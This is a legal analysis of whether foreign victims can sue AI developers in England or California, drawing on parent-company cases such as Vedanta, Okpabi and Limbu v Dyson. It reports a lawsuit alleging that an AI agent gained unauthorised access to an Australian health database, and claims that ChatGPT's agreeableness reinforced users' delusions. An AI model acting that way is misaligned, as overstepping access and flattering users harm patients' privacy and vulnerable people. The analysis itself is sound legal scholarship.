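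The harder issue was whether England was the proper place for the case. The trial judge had found that almost everything pointed to Zambia. But because of *Owusu*, he could not stop the villagers from suing Vedanta in England. If he kept Konkola out of that case, courts in England and Zambia might both hold trials about the same pollution and reach conflicting results. He called this "unthinkable" and let the villagers sue Konkola in England too.

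The UK Supreme Court held that this was a mistake. Vedanta had offered to accept the jurisdiction of Zambia's courts, so the villagers could have sued both companies there. They had created the risk of conflicting judgments themselves by choosing to sue Vedanta in England, so that risk could not be a "trump card". Lord Briggs weighed the other factors again. The emissions, the mining licence, the regulator's records, the claimants and most of the witnesses were in Zambia. He gave little weight to the documents in England because they could easily be scanned and sent. The villagers would have lost on this issue if they could have got substantial justice in Zambia.

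The claimants won only because they were poor and Zambia had too few suitable lawyers. The evidence included earlier Zambian cases. In one, about 2,000 people sued Konkola over a 2006 discharge from the same mine. They proved that the company was liable, but their lawyers could pay for medical reports for only 12 of them, and Zambia's Supreme Court dismissed nearly all the other claims. In another case, about radiation, the claimants lost because they could not afford an expert to prove what had caused their injuries.

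The trial judge worried that he might be accused of "colonial condescension" for letting the case go ahead in England, but he based his finding on money and lawyers and did not criticise Zambia's judges. Judge Keenan had a similar worry in the Bhopal case, and he sent it to India.

Disputes over jurisdiction are themselves expensive. The parties in *Vedanta* gave the Supreme Court 8,945 pages of documents and cited 142 legal authorities, though Lord Briggs said the appeal involved only one difficult point of law. He repeated an earlier warning that a rich party can use a long dispute of this kind to wear down a poor one.

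### *Limbu v Dyson*

The European rules stopped applying to new English cases at the end of 2020, so companies could again ask for a stay. In the first major test, 23 migrant workers from Nepal and Bangladesh and the estate of a 24th sued the vacuum cleaner maker Dyson in 2022.

The Court of Appeal's *Dhan Kumar Limbu & Ors v Dyson Technology Limited & Ors* (2024) sets out the workers' allegations. Between 2011 and 2022, recruiters brought them to two factories in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, where the Malaysian company ATA and a sister company made parts for Dyson. They arrived in debt to the recruiters and had to hand over their passports. They worked 12-hour shifts and compulsory overtime for less than the minimum wage, and lived in dirty, overcrowded housing that they could not freely leave. Dhan Kumar Limbu, who passed information to the British labour rights specialist Andy Hall, said that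 the police had arrested and assaulted him with the factory's help.

Dyson did not own the factories, but the workers sued two English Dyson companies because the companies had written mandatory policies for suppliers on forced labour, working hours and accommodation, and had allegedly failed to enforce them. Hall had also been telling the English companies about the abuse since August 2019. The workers had not planned to sue Dyson's Malaysian company, but added it after Dyson's lawyers said it was responsible for labour standards at suppliers in the region.

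In October 2023 the High Court stayed the case against the English companies and refused to let the workers sue the Malaysian company in England. The judge, Clive Sheldon, thought that Malaysia was the "centre of gravity" because the mistreatment had happened there, and that Malaysian judges should decide the claims' new questions of Malaysian law. EAPIL Blog's *Limbu v Dyson* (2025), a commentary for specialists in cross-border law, repeats an earlier description of this ruling as a "Brexit Dividend" for the defendants.

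Sheldon also rejected the workers' argument at the second stage. They had good reason to fear for their safety if they testified in Malaysia, but he thought they could testify by video link. Malaysian lawyers would take the case for about £200 in advance and a fee if they won. Dyson had promised to pay for translators, transcripts, some expert evidence and other costs. By Dyson's figures, this left £328, which Sheldon expected charities to provide. The Malaysian lawyers might not be as good as the English ones, but he thought substantial justice did not require a "Rolls Royce" service.

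On 13 December 2024 the Court of Appeal reversed Sheldon's decision. Lord Justice Popplewell found that Sheldon had focused too narrowly on where the abuse took place. Dyson's policies came from England, Hall's complaints went there, and English managers were mainly responsible for any failure to act on them. Dyson had moved its head office to Singapore in 2019, but at least 3,500 people still worked at its base in Wiltshire, including most of the senior managers. In letters before the suit, Dyson had disputed its responsibility for the abuse more than whether the abuse happened, so the trial would probably concentrate on what the company had done in England.

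Popplewell also thought Sheldon should have given weight to the main defendants being English. A company can reasonably expect to be sued in the country where it is based. Dyson would run its defence from England wherever the case was heard. It had also sued in London over the same events, claiming that a Channel 4 broadcast about the factories was defamatory, but it dropped that suit three months before the appeal hearing.

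The Court of Appeal reversed the decision mainly because of money. It had never seen promises like Dyson's to help pay for the workers' case, and it found six flaws in them. Dyson had little reason to help fund a claim it wanted to defeat, and it could have disputed each expense as unreasonable or unnecessary. To justify an expense, the workers might have had to reveal confidential advice from their lawyers. The promises also covered only the claims as first written, although the workers would almost certainly need to amend those claims after seeing Dyson's internal documents. Popplewell concluded that the workers would be unable to sue in Malaysia, or at least that there was a serious risk of this.

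Popplewell gave some weight to equality of arms, the principle that neither side should have a large advantage in presenting its case. He accepted that Sheldon had been entitled to find that weaker lawyers would not in themselves deny the workers substantial justice. But he counted the imbalance at the first stage, as one reason why England was more appropriate. In England the workers would have experienced solicitors and could testify in person, whereas in Malaysia only Dyson's side would have these advantages.

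This is hard to reconcile with *Lubbe*, where the court told judges to avoid comparing the procedures of different countries. Almost any poor claimant suing a multinational could make the same argument about inequality. Popplewell said inequality was only one factor and the case had unusual features, so other judges may give it less weight. Forum non conveniens seems to survive in English human rights and environmental cases, although the title of the EAPIL Blog commentary asks whether *Limbu* means its death. The court applied the ordinary *Spiliada* test, and a company whose overseas managers made the important decisions could still get a stay.

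The Supreme Court refused to hear Dyson's appeal in 2025. The High Court then set a trial for April 2027, but the parties settled on 26 February 2026, according to Leigh Day's *Dhan Kumar Limbu and others v Dyson Technology Limited* (2026). Dyson did not admit liability. The announcement gave no sum, but said the parties had considered the expense of litigation. Dyson may have settled partly because it could no longer get the case moved to Malaysia, but neither side said so. The workers had spent about three years establishing where they could sue, and no court decided whether Dyson owed them anything.

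The High Court considered a similar dispute in November 2026, when it had to decide whether 129 Burmese workers could sue the supermarket chain Tesco and the auditing company Intertek in England over conditions at a clothing factory in Thailand. The workers allege that they worked up to 99 hours a week for as little as £4 a day, according to IBTimes UK's *Workers Making Tesco Clothing Say They Worked 99-Hour Weeks* (2026).

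### Could victims use this against AI developers?

Stability AI is the simplest example, because it is based in London. Suppose a student in the Philippines uses its image generator to make sexual pictures of a classmate, and the classmate sues the company in England for releasing the model without adequate safeguards. Stability AI could point out that the student, the victim and the harm were all in the Philippines. The classmate could reply, as Dyson's workers did, that her complaint is about decisions by managers in England. A&O Shearman's *English courts take jurisdiction over Malaysian forced labour allegations* suggests that *Limbu* helps claimants most in cases like this, which focus on management decisions by an English company.

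If the victim could not afford to sue at home, she would also have a good argument at the second stage. To prove that a different safeguard would have prevented the pictures, she would probably need experts in machine learning, just as Connelly needed scientific experts.

A large group claim might be harder to keep in England. If thousands of foreign chatbot users sued over breakdowns or suicides, the court would have to examine each person's medical history, and it could decide that their own country was the more suitable place for the case, as happened in *Lubbe*. To stay in England, they would then have to show that they could not afford to sue at home. Canadians would struggle to do this, because their country has experienced lawyers and well-run courts. This rule does more for foreign victims than any other part of English law, but it would not have helped the foreigners now suing American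 AI developers much, because nearly all of them are Canadian or British.

Google DeepMind is more complicated because its parent, Alphabet, is American. A foreign victim of Gemini could sue the London company as of right, but she would have to identify something its staff did wrong, such as ignoring a dangerous result in a safety test. If she had a real claim against the London company, she could try to use it as an anchor defendant and add Alphabet or Google.

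The American companies would then argue that England was not the proper place for the case. Their argument would be strong if most of the important decisions had been made in California, and the reasoning in *Limbu* would support it. But a Californian court would offer the victim a jury and wide discovery, so the companies would probably prefer to propose her own country as the alternative forum. She could then rely on *Connelly* and *Lubbe* if she was too poor to sue there. Before sending the case to California, an English judge would probably want Google to promise not to ask the Californian court to send it somewhere else.

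The English subsidiaries of other American developers would usually make poor anchor defendants. In *Vedanta* the anchor was the parent, which had the power to intervene in its subsidiary's business. A British subsidiary has no such power over its American parent and is not liable for the parent's mistakes. OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in London, but staff who sell subscriptions or talk to the government there have probably done nothing to harm a chatbot user in Nigeria. A victim who has no real claim against the subsidiary cannot use it to bring the parent into the English case.

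The answer could change if an English subsidiary did the work at issue. If the people who reviewed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account had worked for an English subsidiary of OpenAI, the victims could have sued that subsidiary in England and tried to add the American companies as defendants. The presence of other OpenAI staff in London would not have been enough.

Claimants can serve an American company in England without an anchor defendant if it trades there through its own branch rather than a separate subsidiary. The company could still ask for a stay, and it would have a good chance of getting one if neither the decisions nor the harm had anything to do with the branch.

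None of the companies behind the most capable models has an English parent, and only Google does a large part of its model development in England. English courts could hear claims against Stability AI, but its image models are a small part of the industry. They could also hear claims against more specialised British companies, such as Wayve, which develops self-driving software in London. If a car using that software injured someone in Japan, the victim could sue Wayve in England, but she would have to win at the first stage, because Japanese courts could almost certainly give her substantial justice.

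## When does a parent company owe a duty of care to people harmed by a subsidiary abroad?

An English court can agree to hear a claim against a parent company without deciding that the parent is responsible for the harm. In the most important English cases, subsidiaries ran a copper mine in Zambia and oil pipelines in Nigeria, and the parent companies denied responsibility for both. An AI company could make the same argument if a foreign subsidiary, a contractor or a laboratory it owns caused the harm.

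### Owning a company is not enough

The rule that a parent is not liable merely because it owns a subsidiary's shares goes back to *Salomon v Salomon* (1897). A London bootmaker had transferred his business to a company in which he owned nearly all the shares. When the company failed, the House of Lords ruled that its creditors could not make him pay its debts. If a subsidiary poisons a river, the people harmed can claim all of the subsidiary's assets, but the parent normally loses no more than the value of its shares.

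A court can disregard this separation, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil, and make the parent pay what the subsidiary owes. English judges do so only in very limited circumstances, as Bradshaw notes in a commentary on *Vedanta*. In *Prest v Petrodel* (2013), the UK Supreme Court limited veil piercing to cases where someone uses a company to evade an existing legal obligation. The law allows a group to set up a subsidiary to bear the cost of future accidents.

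Victims therefore usually argue, as the Zambian villagers did, that the parent is liable for its own negligence. The court then does not have to pierce the corporate veil, but the victims must show that the parent owed them a duty of care.

### The brick loader and the tea plantation

Cape, the asbestos company in *Lubbe*, also lost the case that established this kind of claim. David Chandler loaded bricks for a Cape subsidiary at Uxbridge, near London, for about 18 months between 1959 and 1962. The subsidiary also made asbestos boards there, in a factory with open sides, and the dust drifted to where he worked. Fifty years later he had asbestosis, a lung disease. By then the subsidiary no longer existed and its insurance did not cover the illness, so he sued the parent.

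Chandler won at trial and again in the Court of Appeal in *Chandler v Cape plc* (2012). Lady Justice Arden "emphatically" rejected any suggestion that she was piercing the corporate veil. She asked only whether Cape had taken on a duty to the subsidiary's workers, and found that it had. Cape had started the asbestos business on the site before selling it to the subsidiary. It employed a doctor who researched the link between asbestos and disease and went to Uxbridge to discuss a sick worker. It also knew that dust was escaping.

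Arden said a parent may owe such a duty where four things are true:

- The parent and the subsidiary are in the same business in the relevant respect.
- The parent knows more, or should know more, about health and safety in that industry.
- The parent knows, or should know, that the subsidiary's way of working is unsafe.
- The parent should foresee that the subsidiary or its workers will rely on it to use its knowledge to protect them.

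A parent can owe a duty of care without completely controlling the subsidiary or regularly interfering in its safety policies. Cape argued that only conduct outside the normal relationship between parent and subsidiary should count. Arden replied that groups of companies run themselves in such different ways that nobody can say what is normal.

Chandler was an Englishman injured in England, but lawyers for people abroad soon brought claims that relied on his case. The Court of Appeal rejected one in *AAA v Unilever plc* (2018). After Kenya's presidential election in December 2007, armed mobs invaded a Unilever subsidiary's tea plantation, where about 100,000 people lived, and attacked members of rival ethnic groups. The 218 claimants included the estates of seven people the mobs had murdered. They said that the subsidiary and its English parent should have had better plans to protect them.

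Unilever had many policies that were mandatory throughout the group. They required national managers to have crisis plans, and those managers had to confirm every year that they had reviewed their risks. But the Kenyan managers had written their own plan, which covered ethnic clashes and the possible evacuation of a targeted group, and had trained their own staff. Unilever had asked for an assurance that a plan existed but had not advised on its contents. No one elsewhere in the group knew more about Kenyan politics than the local managers did, whereas Cape had employed the experts on asbestos.

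Lord Justice Sales thought that a parent would usually owe a duty in two types of case: where it had taken over the management of the activity, alone or jointly with the subsidiary, and where it had advised the subsidiary on how to handle the risk. He added that the same principles apply to a parent as to any outsider, such as a consultant the subsidiary hires.

### *Vedanta* and the published policies

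The villagers in *Vedanta* lived near the Nchanga mine. Konkola, the subsidiary, employed about 16,000 people, most of them at the mine. Vedanta said that it was merely an indirect owner and had only 19 employees of its own, eight of them directors.

The UK Supreme Court held in 2019 that the villagers had an arguable case against it. Lord Briggs explained that owning a subsidiary allows a parent to take over, supervise or advise its management, but does not oblige it to. The parent's duty depends on how far, and in what way, it does so. He did not think this was new law. In 1970 the House of Lords had held that the Home Office could be liable for yachts damaged by young offenders who escaped from its supervision, and he saw a parent's responsibility for a subsidiary as the same sort of question.

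Lord Briggs rejected Vedanta's argument that a parent never takes on a duty merely by issuing group-wide policies and expecting subsidiaries to follow them. He could not see why Cape would have been less responsible to the people who breathed the dust if it had made open-sided asbestos factories its policy worldwide. He also said that a parent might owe a duty if it claimed in published material to supervise its subsidiaries, even if it did not.

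The villagers' evidence included a Vedanta report, *Embedding Sustainability*, in which the company discussed discharges into water and particular problems at the mine, and stated that its own board oversaw all its subsidiaries. Lord Briggs found the villagers' other evidence less persuasive, but thought Vedanta's published statements about setting and enforcing environmental standards were enough on their own to make the case arguable.

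### The four routes in *Okpabi*

Two communities in the Niger Delta relied on this reasoning against Shell. Ogale has about 40,000 people, and in Bille 2,335 individuals sued. They blamed oil spills on the negligence of Shell's Nigerian subsidiary, which ran the pipelines for a joint venture in which Nigeria's state oil company had the largest share. The High Court and then a majority of the Court of Appeal had found no arguable case against the parent. After *Vedanta*, the communities' lawyers reorganised their argument into four ways in which a parent can come to owe a duty, set out in the UK Supreme Court's *Okpabi and others v Royal Dutch Shell Plc and another* (2021):

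1. It takes over the management of the relevant activity or shares it with the subsidiary.
2. It gives defective advice, or issues defective group-wide policies that the subsidiary implements as a matter of course.
3. It issues group-wide policies and takes active steps to see that the subsidiary implements them.
4. It holds itself out as supervising and controlling the subsidiary to a particular degree.

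Lord Hamblen accepted these as convenient headings, but warned that they are not special tests for parent companies and that judges should not force every case into one of them.

He also thought the Court of Appeal had paid too much attention to control. In a sense every parent controls its subsidiaries. The issue is whether the parent took part in managing the activity that did the harm, and a subsidiary can keep formal control of its business while people from the parent run part of it.

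A former employee of the Nigerian subsidiary had given the communities an internal document, the Shell Control Framework. It described Shell's work as organised into businesses and functions that cut across its separate companies and answered to the parent's chief executive. Approval within this structure generally came before a local company's formal decision. The communities also alleged that the parent's executive pay, including bonuses, depended partly on the subsidiary's record on sustainable development. The justices found the case arguable on the basis of shared management and enforced policies. They did not rule on defective policies or holding out, and noted that the communities had not yet identified a systemic error in Shell's policies.

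In *Vedanta* and *Okpabi*, the Supreme Court decided only that the claimants had a real prospect of proving at trial that the parent owed them a duty. It accepted the facts they alleged unless these were demonstrably untrue or unsupportable. The bar is low because the best evidence of who ran which operations is in the companies' internal files, which claimants do not see until disclosure. In *Okpabi*, Lord Hamblen criticised the lower courts for holding a "mini-trial" on witness statements before that stage. A court today might therefore be less ready to accept the word of Unilever's managers than the Court of Appeal was in 2018. The tea workers might still lose, since the documents they had obtained supported the managers' account.

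### What happened to the claims

Vedanta and Konkola settled in January 2021 without admitting liability. The settlement covered more than 2,500 villagers, including 643 children, according to the villagers' law firm, Leigh Day. No court has decided whether Vedanta owed them a duty of care.

The Nigerian claims began in 2015 and have still not reached a full trial. A High Court judge classified them as "global claims". Leigh Day's *Bille and Ogale legal briefing* explains that this would have required the communities to prove that Shell's spills were the only cause of all the pollution in their area. The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in October 2024.

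In June 2025, after a four-week hearing, Mrs Justice May decided a series of questions about Nigerian law in the High Court case *Alame & Ors v Shell PLC & Anor* (2025). Some of the claims survived and others did not, and each side's lawyers described the result as a success. Leigh Day (2025) announced that Shell had failed to narrow the trial and could be liable for spills going back many years. Templars, a Nigerian firm whose expert's opinions the judge largely preferred, wrote that Shell had won on most of the issues. One of these was the deadline for suing, which May set at five years for the private law claims, according to City AM's *Shell to face High Court trial over legacy oil pollution in 2027*.

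Two rulings in September 2026 went better for the communities. Solicitors Journal's *Alame v Shell* (2026) reports that Mrs Justice Lambert let the Bille claimants argue that Shell is liable for all the spills in their area between 2011 and 2013, including spills that nobody has individually identified. She also refused to postpone an allegation that bears directly on the parent's duty. Shell's witnesses had said in evidence that the Nigerian subsidiary was wholly autonomous when Shell was trying to keep the case out of England. allAfrica's *Shell Faces Trial Over Alleged Misleading Evidence in Nigeria Oil Spill Case* (2026) reports that the Bille claimants say Shell knew its evidence was false or misleading. Shell wanted the court to consider the allegation only if the claimants won the main trial, but the judge thought it could affect the credibility of witnesses Shell intends to call.

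The allegation remains unproven. The full trial is due to start in May 2027, and Shell blames most of the damage on "endemic oil theft" by criminal gangs, according to Law360's *Shell Blames Nigerian Oil Spills On Criminal Theft Gangs*. But disclosure has already produced the sort of evidence the Supreme Court expected. allAfrica describes emails and presentations in which Shell executives repeatedly raised concerns about the condition of a major pipeline that stayed in use for years. How much this evidence helps the case against the parent company depends on which company those executives worked for.

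The trial could produce the first final ruling in which an English court applies the *Vedanta* principles to a foreign subsidiary. In November 2025 the High Court found the mining company BHP liable for the collapse of a dam in Brazil, but it did so under Brazilian law, which is stricter on polluters.

### Why American courts are harder

Most parents of AI companies are American, and American courts let a parent supervise a subsidiary more closely before holding it responsible. The leading case is *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), about a chemical plant in Michigan that contaminated the ground. The federal government wanted the plant's former parent company to pay for the clean-up, under a statute that imposes the cost on whoever "operates" a polluting facility.

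The US Supreme Court held that the parent would be liable for the subsidiary's operation of the plant only if a court could pierce the corporate veil. The parent would be liable in its own right if it had operated the plant itself, by managing or directing work specifically related to pollution. Monitoring the subsidiary's performance, supervising its budget and setting general policies did not count, because any investor with a controlling stake might do the same. Parents and subsidiaries often share directors, and the Court told judges to presume that these directors act for the subsidiary when they make decisions about its plant. It sent the case back to the lower courts mainly because a man who worked only for the parent had played a conspicuous part in the plant's environmental affairs.

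*Bestfoods* interpreted a pollution statute, but state courts have used similar reasoning in negligence cases. In *Forsythe v. Clark USA* (2007), two mechanics had died in a fire at an Illinois refinery, and their families blamed cost-cutting by the parent. The Illinois Supreme Court let the case continue. It held that a parent can be liable if it imposes a budget strategy and carries it out through its own specific directions, going beyond the normal control of an owner and disregarding the subsidiary's interests, but that bad budgeting alone is not enough. In *Waste Management v. Superior Court* (2004), a California appeals court had similarly rejected a claim that a parent was liable for a worker's death because it controlled its subsidiary's spending.

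In the United States, a parent's normal supervision of a subsidiary cannot create a duty of care, and group-wide safety policies usually count as normal supervision. This is close to the test that Cape proposed in *Chandler*, which the English judges refused to adopt. English law does not automatically exempt any kind of supervision.

American courts have also been reluctant to treat a company's code of conduct as a promise to protect people. In *Doe v. Wal-Mart* (2009), workers from China, Bangladesh and three other countries sued Walmart in California over conditions at its suppliers' factories. Walmart had imposed labour standards on the suppliers. The Ninth Circuit held that Walmart had reserved a right to inspect the factories but had not taken on a duty to the workers to do so. In *Limbu*, Dyson faced a similar argument about its policies for suppliers and settled.

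An American plaintiff also must allege enough facts to make her claim plausible before she gets discovery. An English claimant has to plead her case before disclosure too, but the judge must take account of what the disclosed documents may reasonably be expected to reveal.

Some foreign plaintiffs have kept an American parent company in a case by arguing that its subsidiary acted as its agent. In *Bowoto v. Chevron*, Nigerians sued the Californian oil company over a military attack on people who had occupied one of its subsidiary's offshore facilities in 1998. In 2004 a federal judge in San Francisco found enough evidence of the parent's unusually close involvement to let the case continue. It went to trial in 2008, and the jury sided with Chevron.

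### Does the rule discourage supervision?

A cautious lawyer might conclude from these cases that a parent should advise less, publish less and ask fewer questions. Unilever avoided liability after leaving its Kenyan managers to plan for trouble, while the work of a doctor Cape employed to study asbestos disease helped to prove that Cape owed a duty. Companies' lawyers noticed the problem of what to put in writing. The day after *Vedanta*, Hughes-Jennett and Hood (2019) published an analysis focused on what the case meant for multinationals' human rights policies.

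One reply is that a parent can owe a duty without breaching it. A parent that supervises competently will usually have taken reasonable care, and there will be fewer accidents for it to be sued over. The English rule poses the greatest risk to a parent that gets involved in its subsidiary's operations and does so badly.

Withdrawing from supervision is also difficult, because investors, regulators and customers want parents to publish safety standards. A parent that keeps publishing standards but quietly stops enforcing them risks liability for claiming to supervise when it doesn't. A parent that knows more than its subsidiary cannot always protect itself by saying nothing, since Chandler's complaint was that Cape had failed to give advice.

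These replies weaken the objection but do not fully answer it. A parent that knows little, says little and leaves everything to local managers still has a strong position in England and a stronger one in the United States. Judges can do little about this while the parent's duty depends on what it chose to do, but legislators can. A 2017 French law requires the largest companies to make and carry out plans to prevent serious harm by their subsidiaries and suppliers, so a parent that does nothing breaks the law.

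The objection is weaker where the parent makes the dangerous product. A mining group can let its Zambian managers run the Zambian mine. But an AI developer's foreign sales subsidiary does not usually train the model or decide how it responds to a suicidal user, so nobody would do the safety work if the parent stepped back.

### Applying the routes to AI companies

Suppose a Californian developer has an Irish subsidiary whose staff review European accounts that the safety system has flagged for violence. They decide not to call the police about a user, who then attacks someone in Spain. The victim could sue the subsidiary. To reach the parent under the English principles, she would look for evidence of this kind:

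| Route | What the parent might have done |
|---|---|
| Shared management | Its staff in San Francisco made the final decision in difficult cases |
| Defective policy | It set the threshold for calling the police too high, and the Irish reviewers applied it as written |
| Enforced policy | It trained the reviewers, checked their decisions and corrected those who departed from its rules |
| Holding out | It told the public that its own experts oversaw every dangerous account, when they did not |

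The defective policy may be the easiest of these routes to prove, because a developer is likely to write one rule for the whole world. An English judge, whom Sales quoted in *Unilever*, gave the example of a parent that makes its subsidiaries follow a recipe for a food that turns out to injure people. An AI model resembles the recipe because the subsidiary offers it to customers much as it arrives from headquarters. But if the model itself caused the harm, the victim may not need any of these routes, because she can claim that the developer itself was negligent. In the Spanish case, she would still have to show that anyone owed a duty to a stranger whom a user attacked.

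Contractors that label data or moderate content, like the firms Meta hired in Kenya, raise a similar problem, although the developer does not own them. English courts apply the same principles to a parent company as to any third party, so a worker does not need to show that the developer owned the firm that employed her. Opinio Juris' *Implication of UK Supreme Court decision in Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019) discussed what the ruling could mean for supply chains. A developer that only buys finished labels probably owes the labellers no duty of care. There is a stronger case for a duty if the developer chooses the images, sets the hourly quota and decides how much counselling the workers get, because it then shares in managing the work that injures them.

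In California, a company that hires a contractor is normally not liable to the contractor's injured workers. The state's Supreme Court held in *Hooker v. Department of Transportation* (2002) that the hiring company can be liable if it kept control over safety and used that control in a way that contributed to the injury. A worker who could show that the developer's own software set a harmful pace of work would have an argument under that rule, if California law governed her claim.

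An AI laboratory owned by a larger company can usually pay damages itself. Someone harmed by a model that Google DeepMind developed in London might still want to add Alphabet as a defendant to get its records or to sue in California, but she would hardly need its money. To establish that Alphabet owed her a duty, she would have to show that its executives took part in the decision that hurt her, for example by bringing a release date forward against the safety team's advice. Approving the laboratory's annual budget would not be enough in California and probably not in England. If SpaceX keeps xAI as a separate company, the same would be true of a claim against SpaceX over Grok.

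OpenAI's foundation is unusual because its safety committee can stop the release of a model, under the terms on which Delaware's attorney general accepted the company's restructuring in October 2025. On Lord Briggs's reasoning, that power is only an opportunity to intervene and doesn't by itself create a duty of care. If the committee examined a model's test results and approved its release, a victim could argue that it shared in the decision. A committee that never looked at the results would be harder to blame. The objection that this rule discourages supervision therefore applies here too, even though supervision by the committee is very desirable.

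### What a published safety framework might prove

Several leading developers have published safety frameworks that list dangerous capabilities a model might have, tests for them and the precautions the developers will take. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A foreign victim's lawyers would read these documents in much the same way as the Zambian villagers' lawyers read *Embedding Sustainability*.

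A framework could help show who made the decisions. If the parent's chief executive or a committee of its board has to approve every release, the parent can't easily say that a subsidiary was acting independently. The framework could also show that the company had foreseen a type of harm and what it considered a reasonable precaution. In England, such statements might be enough to get a claim to trial. In an American court, the parent would cite *Bestfoods* and reply that it had only set general policies. That reply would be weaker if the framework gave a named officer of the parent the power to block a particular model, because the officer would be making a specific decision about the product that did the harm.

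The holding-out argument is less certain. Lord Briggs did not say that the victims must have read or relied on the parent's statements, and the justices in *Okpabi* declined to rule on the point. A firm commitment not to release a model until it passes certain tests is a better basis for the argument than the right to inspect that Walmart reserved. But developers can revise their frameworks, and often word them to leave room for judgement.

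The largest developers may not be able to avoid the risk by publishing nothing, because a law California passed in 2025 requires them to publish a framework. They could argue that a document they were forced to write is not a voluntary assumption of responsibility, but Shell's case suggests that an English court would still consider it. The first judge did not rely on public documents that Shell produced to meet stock exchange requirements, and the UK Supreme Court agreed with the Court of Appeal that this was a mistake.

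The larger limitation is that the frameworks mainly cover catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and have much less to do with one user's suicide or a school shooting. For someone in Maya Gebala's position, the internal rules on when to call the police, and the messages in which staff argued about applying them, would be far better evidence of who was in charge.

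## Would an AI developer owe a duty to people its model harms in another country?

Most people harmed by a chatbot do not need to rely on the law of parent company liability. Kristie Carrier, for example, is suing over a model that OpenAI itself trained and operated.

Some harms do not involve a user. In November 2026 four American non-profits sued five developers in San Francisco, asking the court to order changes to how the developers operate. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, acted without human direction. One agent allegedly gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. If Australian patients sued the developer over that, the harm would not have come through a subsidiary, customer or criminal. Their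 difficulty would be that negligence law compensates physical injury much more readily than lost privacy.

How much a developer can do to prevent harm depends on how it supplies the model. OpenAI runs ChatGPT as a service, so it can read conversations, change the model quickly and close accounts. A developer that releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, gives up these powers. Anyone can download the weights, change the model and run it on their own computer, where the developer can't monitor it. Another business may also build the model into its own product, such as a tutoring or companion app, often by paying the developer for each reply. The developer can then end the business's access, but may know little about the people using the app.

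### Carelessness towards users

Under a California statute of 1872, everyone is responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. A company whose own conduct created a risk therefore owes a duty of care unless a court finds a good reason to make an exception. In *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), the state's Supreme Court listed what judges should consider when deciding whether to make one, including how foreseeable the harm was, how closely the defendant's conduct was connected to it, and the burden a duty would impose on defendants and the community.

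A developer could hardly deny that it foresaw foreign users. According to the plaintiffs' memorandum in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, 67.7 million of them in the United States. On those figures, more than 90% of users were in other countries.

But foreseeable harm does not always create a duty. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), a worker allegedly caught Covid-19 on a building site and infected his wife. The California Supreme Court accepted that employers could foresee this, but refused to impose a duty towards employees' households because the number of possible claims was so large. A developer with hundreds of millions of users will probably cite that case. The plaintiffs can reply that a developer decides how its model behaves, unlike an employer, who does not make the virus.

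*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) was the first important ruling about chatbots. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of talking to characters on the Character.AI app. Judge Anne Conway held that his mother had plausibly alleged a duty of care, because the company had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app. She applied Florida law to unproven allegations, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written for companies' lawyers early in 2026, noted that courts had not adopted any general theory of duty or defect for AI.

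The coordinated cases in San Francisco may produce more authority. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy brought twelve suits against OpenAI from courts around California together under one judge. In the memorandum requesting coordination, the plaintiffs blamed ChatGPT's memory of intimate details, its human-like mannerisms and its tendency to agree with users. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that Tech Justice Law, the group behind many of the suits, expected four more to join in October.

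The twelve plaintiffs include Allan Brooks, the Ontario recruiter who blames ChatGPT for his mental-health crisis, and the bank handling the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her in Connecticut after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his paranoid beliefs about her. The judge may have to consider whether a developer owes a duty to a foreign user and to a non-user, although none of the original twelve cases seems to involve a foreign non-user, as Maya Gebala's does. No ruling on duty in the coordinated cases appears to have been reported by early December.

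### Is a model a product?

Strict product liability would spare the victim from proving carelessness. In California, it has covered bystanders as well as buyers since *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), so Gebala could use it even though she was not a ChatGPT user. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California courts can also require a manufacturer to prove that a design's benefits outweigh its risks, once the victim shows that the design caused her injury. This would help Gebala because an AI company knows far more than she does about the alternatives it rejected.

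Under *Barker*, a victim can also argue that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who killed himself after using ChatGPT, make this argument, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal post.

A failure-to-warn claim is less useful to a bystander. An on-screen warning might have helped Alice Carrier or her family, but warning someone who intends to kill protects nobody. In *Lyons v. OpenAI*, a separate federal case about the suicide of Suzanne Adams's son, Judge Richard Seeborg said such claims depend on which risks the company knew about. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports his view that OpenAI's knowledge of the risk of self-harm might differ from its knowledge of the risk to others.

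All this assumes that the model is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopaedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that product liability covers the physical book but not the ideas in it. It suggested that product liability might cover software that fails to do what it was designed to do. A chatbot has something in common with both the ideas in a book and such software, because it is software that mostly produces words.

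In *Garcia*, Judge Conway separated content from design, allowing claims about how the app worked but not claims about the ideas it expressed. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) gives default settings, reinforcement loops and missing safeguards as examples of design. Content and design are harder to separate than these examples suggest, because a developer changes what a chatbot writes partly by changing its training. A complaint that ChatGPT is too agreeable is therefore about both content and design.

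Judges in California disagree about whether social media platforms are products. According to National Law Review, a state judge thought Facebook was more like a service than a product, while a federal judge examined each of the platforms' features separately. A claimant who loses this argument can still win in negligence. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a trial over addictive platform design, the judge kept the product claims from the jury because she did not consider the platforms products. The jurors still found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

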